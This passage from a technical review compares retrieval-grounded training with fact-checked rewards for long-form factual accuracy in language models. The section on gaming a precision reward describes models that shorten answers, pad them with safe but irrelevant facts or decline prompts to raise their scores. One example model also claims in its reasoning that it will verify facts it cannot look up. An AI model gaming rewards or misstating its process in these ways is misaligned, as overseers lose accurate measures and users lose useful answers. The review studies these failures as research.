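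Niu and colleagues compared ArbGraph with plain retrieval and five other systems that reason about or verify evidence. The table shows the best rival on each measure.

| Test and writing model | Plain retrieval | Best rival | ArbGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recall on LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Fact recall on LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 81.7 | 84.9 |
| Claims with support on RAGChecker, Qwen3-4B | 32.2 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
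| Claims with support on RAGChecker, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 39.7 | 51.5 |
| Hallucinations on RAGChecker, Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| Hallucinations on RAGChecker, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 41.8 | 36.3 |

ArbGraph beat plain retrieval by a wide margin without losing coverage, but resolving conflicts accounts for only part of the improvement. The tests weren't limited to questions with conflicting evidence, and every document came from Wikipedia, which probably contradicts itself less than the open web. When Niu and colleagues replaced the repeated rounds with a single decision, fact recall for Qwen3-4B fell from 83.3 to 72.2. Skipping the initial removal of irrelevant claims lowered it almost as much, to 74.0.

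The model that settled conflicts was right in 96% of 50 cases checked by hand. But it judges each claim by the other claims that support it, so it can make mistakes when sources share an error. If three documents repeat the same wrong date in different contexts, the model could reject the correct date.

### True claims in a false biography

Even when every claim matches a reliable passage, the answer as a whole can be false. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, which combines two men of that name. The birth year is a swimmer's, and the death year is that of a man involved in American football. FActScore checks each claim separately against Wikipedia, so it gave the biography a score of 100%.

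Chiang and Lee (2024) proposed a stricter score, D-FActScore, in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia article that best fits the group, and checks the group against that article alone. They collected 500 names, shared on average by 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages, and gave models five retrieved passages per name. Annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

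| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People whose facts appear | People a reader would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it copied more sentences from the passages, but it came last on D-FActScore because it combined different people's lives. ChatGPT usually described each person separately. A larger model didn't solve the problem, since Llama 2 70B scored 86.4 and the 13B version 86.0 in a separate automatic evaluation on all 500 names. The automatic scores were also too high. On the biographies that people had checked, the gap between Llama 13B's FActScore and D-FActScore was 9 points under automatic scoring, while the annotators found 16.

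Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so this error should be less common in ordinary biographies. They also didn't test a model with grounded training, but such training could easily miss the error. Self-RAG, for example, judges each sentence against a single passage, so two consecutive sentences could both be fully supported even if their passages come from articles about different people. Citation recall can miss the error in the same way.

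True claims can also combine into a false one without any confusion over names. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but the second does not explain the first.

### Precision by length and position

Longer answers tend to be less precise, so training that appears to improve precision may only have made answers shorter. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* measured the effect of length in GPT-4o, which was given no passages. The researchers asked for 183 biographies and 140 descriptions of other subjects at five lengths, and checked claims against Wikipedia, then, if necessary, Google Search. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

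The additional text in a longer biography is less accurate than the biography's average. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, then the other 400 words are about 89.5% accurate. The 500-word biography contains almost nine times as many false claims as the 100-word one.

Precision fell most after the first sentence of a biography, from 97.1% to 92.0% in the second. All sentences after the first averaged 90.8%. Opening sentences usually give basic facts such as a person's profession, which a model is more likely to get right.

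The researchers tested three explanations for the decline:

- Early errors might lead to later ones. The researchers put false details into the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, slightly higher than with the original sentence.
- A long preceding text might itself cause errors. They had GPT-4o write 200 words on a person's career after a section on the person's early life. Lengthening that section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the precision of the career section by only 0.2 points.
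- The model might run out of facts it knows well. They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, covering the same topics equally overall. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics.

Only the third explanation had much support. It suggests that retrieval should help more as an answer gets longer, because new passages can supply facts after the model has used up the ones it knows. But retrieval doesn't necessarily stop the decline, which also appeared in Perplexity AI's biographies even though it had a search engine.

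Citations may also become less reliable as an answer grows. The earlier results for Self-RAG, such as its biography of Sergei Bodrov, are consistent with this, but Asai and colleagues didn't compare early and late citations across many long answers.

Self-RAG's 7B version sometimes beats its 13B version, apparently by writing shorter answers. GPT-4o gained 4 points just from being told to write 100 words instead of 500, more than the 7B version's 3-point lead over its fine-tuned control on biographies. The effect of length may be smaller for models with passages, but a fair comparison would still have to match the number of claims, as the LMLM's biographies nearly did.

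## Grounded training compared with fact-checking in the reward

Grounded training targets factual accuracy indirectly, by teaching a model to write what its passages support. Another option is to let the model write from memory, then split its answer into claims, check them against evidence that only the checker sees, and train the model on the results.

If fact-checking in the reward works, the model's weights become more reliable. Developers need a retriever only during training, so a failed search can't spoil an answer afterwards. The training signal is also closer to truth than prediction loss is. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is right, but the model's loss is very high if the training text uses any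 other wording. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and cities, including wrong ones, gets a lower loss, even though a fact-checker would prefer the first model.

### Preference tuning on FActScore

Tian and colleagues turned FActScore from a test into a training signal:

1. Llama 1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions.
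2. GPT-3.5 split each text into claims, and a small fact-checking model compared the claims with Wikipedia.
3. For every pair of texts on the same prompt, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred text. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people gave up to 13,320.
4. The model trained on the pairs with DPO.

DPO compares the model's probability p for each text with the probability p₀ it gave before this training:

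loss = −log logistic(β × [log(p / p₀) for the better text − log(p / p₀) for the worse text])

When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once the better text's log-probability has risen by 5 and the worse one's has fallen by 5.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on new people and medical conditions. None of the models had passages when answering.

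| Llama 2 7B | True claims, biographies | False claims, biographies | Precision, biographies | Precision, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| DPO on FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| DPO on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 70.4 |

DPO on FActScore removed about 60% of the false claims in biographies and increased the number of true ones by 40%. The method in the last row used no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. This method achieved three quarters of the FActScore method's gain in precision on biographies, so much of the benefit seems to come from teaching a model to leave out claims it is unsure of.

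People also checked the Llama 1 version and found that precision rose from 58% to 85% on biographies, about the same gain as the automatic scorer measured. On medical answers, they found a gain of 18 points, compared with the scorer's 27. The biographies covered only 59 people, all well known. The trained models also wrote less conversationally and sometimes gave events out of order. Lin and colleagues note that tuning for factuality alone can make a model worse at following instructions.

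DPO treats each text as a whole, so it also makes any false claims in the preferred text more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence as correct or incorrect, then training the model only on correct sentences in the preferred text and incorrect ones in the rejected text.

### Checking new answers during training

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of texts before training began. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* instead checks new answers as the model changes, using the GRPO method described earlier. The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and taught it to reason before answering. In a short supervised stage, the model learned from the most accurate of ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts. It then answered each of about 4,000 more prompts four times, and a version of VeriScore checked the claims in those answers against Google results.

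The table gives averages over six sets of prompts for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the untrained model's.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised stage | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

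The final model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. DPO gave almost the same precision, so the main advantage of checking new answers was that they stayed detailed and helpful. Almost a third of the final model's claims still lacked support.

In one example, the untrained model gave the wrong founder and the wrong exact founding date for New York's Bellevue Hospital. The trained model left out the founder and gave only a year. Its reasoning includes phrases such as "I'll verify its history", although it had no way to look anything up.

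### How models game a precision reward

A precision reward can encourage models to write less. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are true, adding a claim with probability q of being true raises expected precision only if q is greater than F/T. Leaving out a claim that is less likely to be true than the answer's average therefore raises the expected reward, even if the claim is useful. Adding safe claims that have little to do with the question also raises it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes an early run in which the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

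Their reward has three terms:

r = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail and the third relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Here is what the formula does to three made-up answers, of which the judge prefers only the first:

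| Answer | Plain precision | First term only | With relevance (μ = 0.1) | With relevance and detail (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, 22 of 25 claims true | 0.88 | 0.85 | **0.95** | 1.26 |
| Padded with general facts, 38 of 40 true | 0.95 | **0.93** | 0.93 | **1.29** |
| Two claims, both true | **1.00** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Plain precision ranks the two-claim answer first. Adding 1 to the denominator is enough to move it to last of the three, but the padded answer then ranks first. The relevance term moves the on-topic answer to first place, but it loses that place if the detail term is large.

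The researchers' own tests show a similar pattern:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The precision-only model's answers were less relevant than the untrained model's but no less detailed, perhaps because the extra 1 in the denominator penalises very short answers. The model with the 23.1-point gain gave more detailed answers even though its reward included only precision and relevance.

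The relevance term doesn't fully solve the problem. It is worth only 0.1, so it can't make up for a larger deficit in precision. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a reward of this kind and found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. For every method they tested that wrote at length, about two fifths of the long answers contained such claims. They also found that the reward from *FLAME* scored the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained on it.

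### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave an answer a reward of 1 if the checker found no contradiction between it and the evidence, and 0 otherwise. They collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. For each answer, the software picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole answer against them in one step.

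They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with several alternatives. The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims in two sets of long answers, and the score on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares answers to general requests.

| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
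| Reward for general quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made the answers less accurate. The all-or-nothing reward beat VeriScore by 6 points on biographies and barely beat it on the other set, but it kept the answers much more helpful. Chen and colleagues don't mention a relevance term when they describe the VeriScore run, so they may not have compared against the full reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both kinds of reward as baselines, and its VeriScore version includes detail and relevance terms.

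The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell from about 21 to 5. This is good evidence that a fact-checked reward can remove errors without removing much correct information.

However, the reward itself gives the model no incentive to write longer answers. If a claim has a 90% chance of passing the check, independently of the others, adding it multiplies the expected reward by 0.9, so leaving it out is always safer. A separate penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the answer from shrinking. In one experiment, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for their main 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so the safe setting probably depends on the model.

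The checker also looks only for contradictions, so a made-up detail that the web pages don't mention can earn full reward. Because the final tests required support for each claim, this weakness didn't inflate the results above.

The training doesn't seem to have taught the model new facts. When Qwen3-8B had to guess on PopQA's short questions, it got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% afterwards. When it could decline, it declined 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can also help a model recall facts it already stores, but it tests only short answers.

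### Training on short and long answers together

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter all-or-nothing check, in which the evidence has to support every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for too little information. The training data mixed short-form questions, long-form questions that came with a document, and long-form questions without one. For the last kind, only the judge saw the evidence.

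The table shows results for the version whose reward also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. Of the three tests, only FACTS Grounding supplies a document with each question. The last two columns are precision multiplied by the number of claims.

| Test and model | Precision before | Precision after | Claims before | Claims after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
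| FActScore, Qwen3-4B | 28.7 | 75.7 | 16.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| FActScore, MiMo-7B | 19.1 | 27.2 | 19.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 89.9 | 97.3 | 22.6 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 84.7 | 91.2 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 14.5 |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 83.6 | 93.1 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B | 85.2 | 94.0 | 14.2 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

Precision rose in every case, but on LongFact and FACTS Grounding the number of true claims fell by between a quarter and more than half. The 47-point gain for Qwen3-4B on FActScore also calls for caution. The test had 100 prompts, and a version trained without the reasoning summaries reached only 52.2%. The share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, but the paper counts an answer with no claims as fully correct. The trained Qwen models declined about 30% of these prompts, so most of the 44% must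 be refusals.

The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to admit ignorance in half of the training prompts. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model never correctly declined an unanswerable question.

They tried two other ways to keep answers informative. A bonus for answers preferred to the original model's didn't raise the number of claims. A bonus based on the number of claims did, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. A reward equal to the share of supported claims gave slightly higher precision than the all-or-nothing version. This counts against Chen and colleagues' view that all-or-nothing rewards work better, although the two groups used different models and checkers.

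### The methods side by side

The first three rows below use grounded training and the rest use a fact-checked reward. DR Tulu isn't included because none of its long-form benchmarks reports factual precision.

| Method | Base model | Passages at answer time | Source of the signal | Gain | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | Llama 2 7B | Yes | Critic trained on GPT-4's labels | 3.0 points on biographies, over a control with passages | Often shorter answers |
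| LMLM | Llama 2 design, 382 million parameters | Database lookups | Masked prediction loss | 17.9 points on biographies, over a model without lookups | Almost none |
| RioRAG | Not specified | Yes | Coverage of facts from web pages | 16.1 points fewer hallucinations, over an untrained model with passages | Longer at first, then shorter |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | No | FActScore | 19.4 points on biographies, over supervised fine-tuning | 17.4 claims to 19.1 |
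| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Llama 3.1 8B | No | VeriScore and a relevance judge | 23.1 points over six sets, over the untrained model | 45.6 claims to 39.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | No | Check for contradictions | 30.4 points on biographies, over the untrained model | 30.0 claims to 13.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | No, on biographies | Check that every claim has support | 47.0 points on biographies, over the untrained model | 16.6 claims to 8.0 |

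The costs are harder to compare because most of the papers don't report total GPU hours.

| Method | Training | Each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | Three passes over 145,619 examples on four A100 GPUs, plus labelling | Retrieval and up to 20 candidates per sentence |
| LMLM | Pretraining from scratch and annotating the whole corpus | Database lookups |
| RioRAG | Reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions, with web pages for each | Retrieval and a longer prompt |
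| Tian and colleagues | Scoring about 3,000 biographies once, then DPO | One answer, no retrieval |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | 72 H100 GPUs, 32 of them for checking claims | Written reasoning, then one answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a 32-billion-parameter checker | Reasoning and a shorter answer |
| Wang and colleagues | 140 steps on 32 A100 GPUs, with a 120-billion-parameter judge | Reasoning and a shorter answer |

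Checking claims can be the slowest part of training with a fact-checked reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that computing a FActScore reward one step at a time took 198 seconds and 52 searches, while VeriScore took 235 seconds and about 336,000 input tokens. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer, so checking the run's roughly 16,000 attempts one after another would take 22 days. Running the steps in parallel cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or less than a day in total. Chen and colleagues' single-step check processed answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore did in their own set-up.

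Fact-checking in the reward adds a cost only during training, while retrieval adds a cost to every answer a grounded system gives. A fact-checked reward therefore becomes cheaper by comparison as people use the model more. But a closed-book model can't cite a source or know about events after its training, however carefully developers design the reward.

### Why 23 points and 3 points don't rank the methods

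Self-RAG's 3-point gain is over a control that already had passages, while the fact-checked reward's 23.1-point gain is over a closed-book model that scored 45.0%. Passages would also have prevented many of the errors that a fact-checked reward removes. Passages alone improved Llama 2 7B's biographies by more than 23.1 points, so the larger gain doesn't show that fact-checking in the reward is the better training method.

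The scales differ too. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* lists untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 25.9% on the FActScore biographies. That falls between the two scores compared earlier, which differ by more than the 23.1-point gain. Self-RAG's scores come from yet another scorer and an older model.

One earlier result, from Lin and colleagues' biography experiment, holds the model and scorer constant. Giving Llama 2 7B passages in its input, without any training, raised its score far more than DPO on FActScore rankings did, though this use of DPO was an early form of fact-checked training. The experiment doesn't test grounded training, because no model was trained with passages in its input.

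No published study appears to train one base model both ways and compare the results on long answers. DR Tulu and the model from Chen and colleagues both started from Qwen3-8B, but their developers tested them on different benchmarks. Wang and colleagues come closest to combining the methods, because some of their training questions included documents and the reward checked every claim. They didn't train separate models with and without the documents, so their results can't show how much each part contributed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* leaves search-engine access for its model to future work.

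### An experiment that could compare them

A fair test would train four copies of one model, such as Qwen3-8B, with the same prompts, number of attempts and training steps:

1. The first copy writes without passages and gets a reward only for relevance and general quality. This controls for the effect of extra training.
2. The second gets the same reward but has retrieved passages in its input.
3. The third has no passages, but its reward also includes a fact-check.
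4. The fourth has both the passages and the fact-check.

All four copies would learn from their own attempts, which avoids training the closed-book copies on facts they don't know. The passages and the fact-checker's evidence would come from the same datastore, so no copy benefits from better information. The researchers would then test each copy with and without passages. Each copy would write only one answer per prompt, so that choosing among candidates can't affect the result.

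A comparison of the two methods would need to report precision, the number of supported claims, F1@K with K set in advance, and the share of prompts each copy of the model declines. It should also compare answers with the same number of claims. The scorer should differ from the training checker, and people should check a sample against sources outside the datastore. Otherwise, a model could get credit for repeating the datastore's errors.

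Suppose the precision scores came out like this:

| Training | Tested without passages | Tested with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45 | 75 |
| Passages | 44 | 80 |
| Fact-checked reward | 65 | 82 |
| Both | 64 | 85 |

In this made-up case, the fact-checked reward adds 20 points without passages but only 7 with them. Grounded training adds 5 points when passages are available. The extra benefit of combining the two, beyond the sum of their separate effects, is

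both − passages − reward + neither = 85 − 80 − 82 + 75 = −2

so the methods overlap slightly. A developer who always supplies passages should compare the 5 points with the 7, and could still gain 3 more from using both. The 20 points matter only to a developer who won't use retrieval.

The experiment would need more prompts than most of these papers used. If the difference in precision between two copies has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the 183 FActScore biographies give a margin of error of about 2.9 points, almost as large as Self-RAG's gain. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 700 prompts. Measuring the overlap to the same margin would take more, because that estimate combines the errors of four scores.
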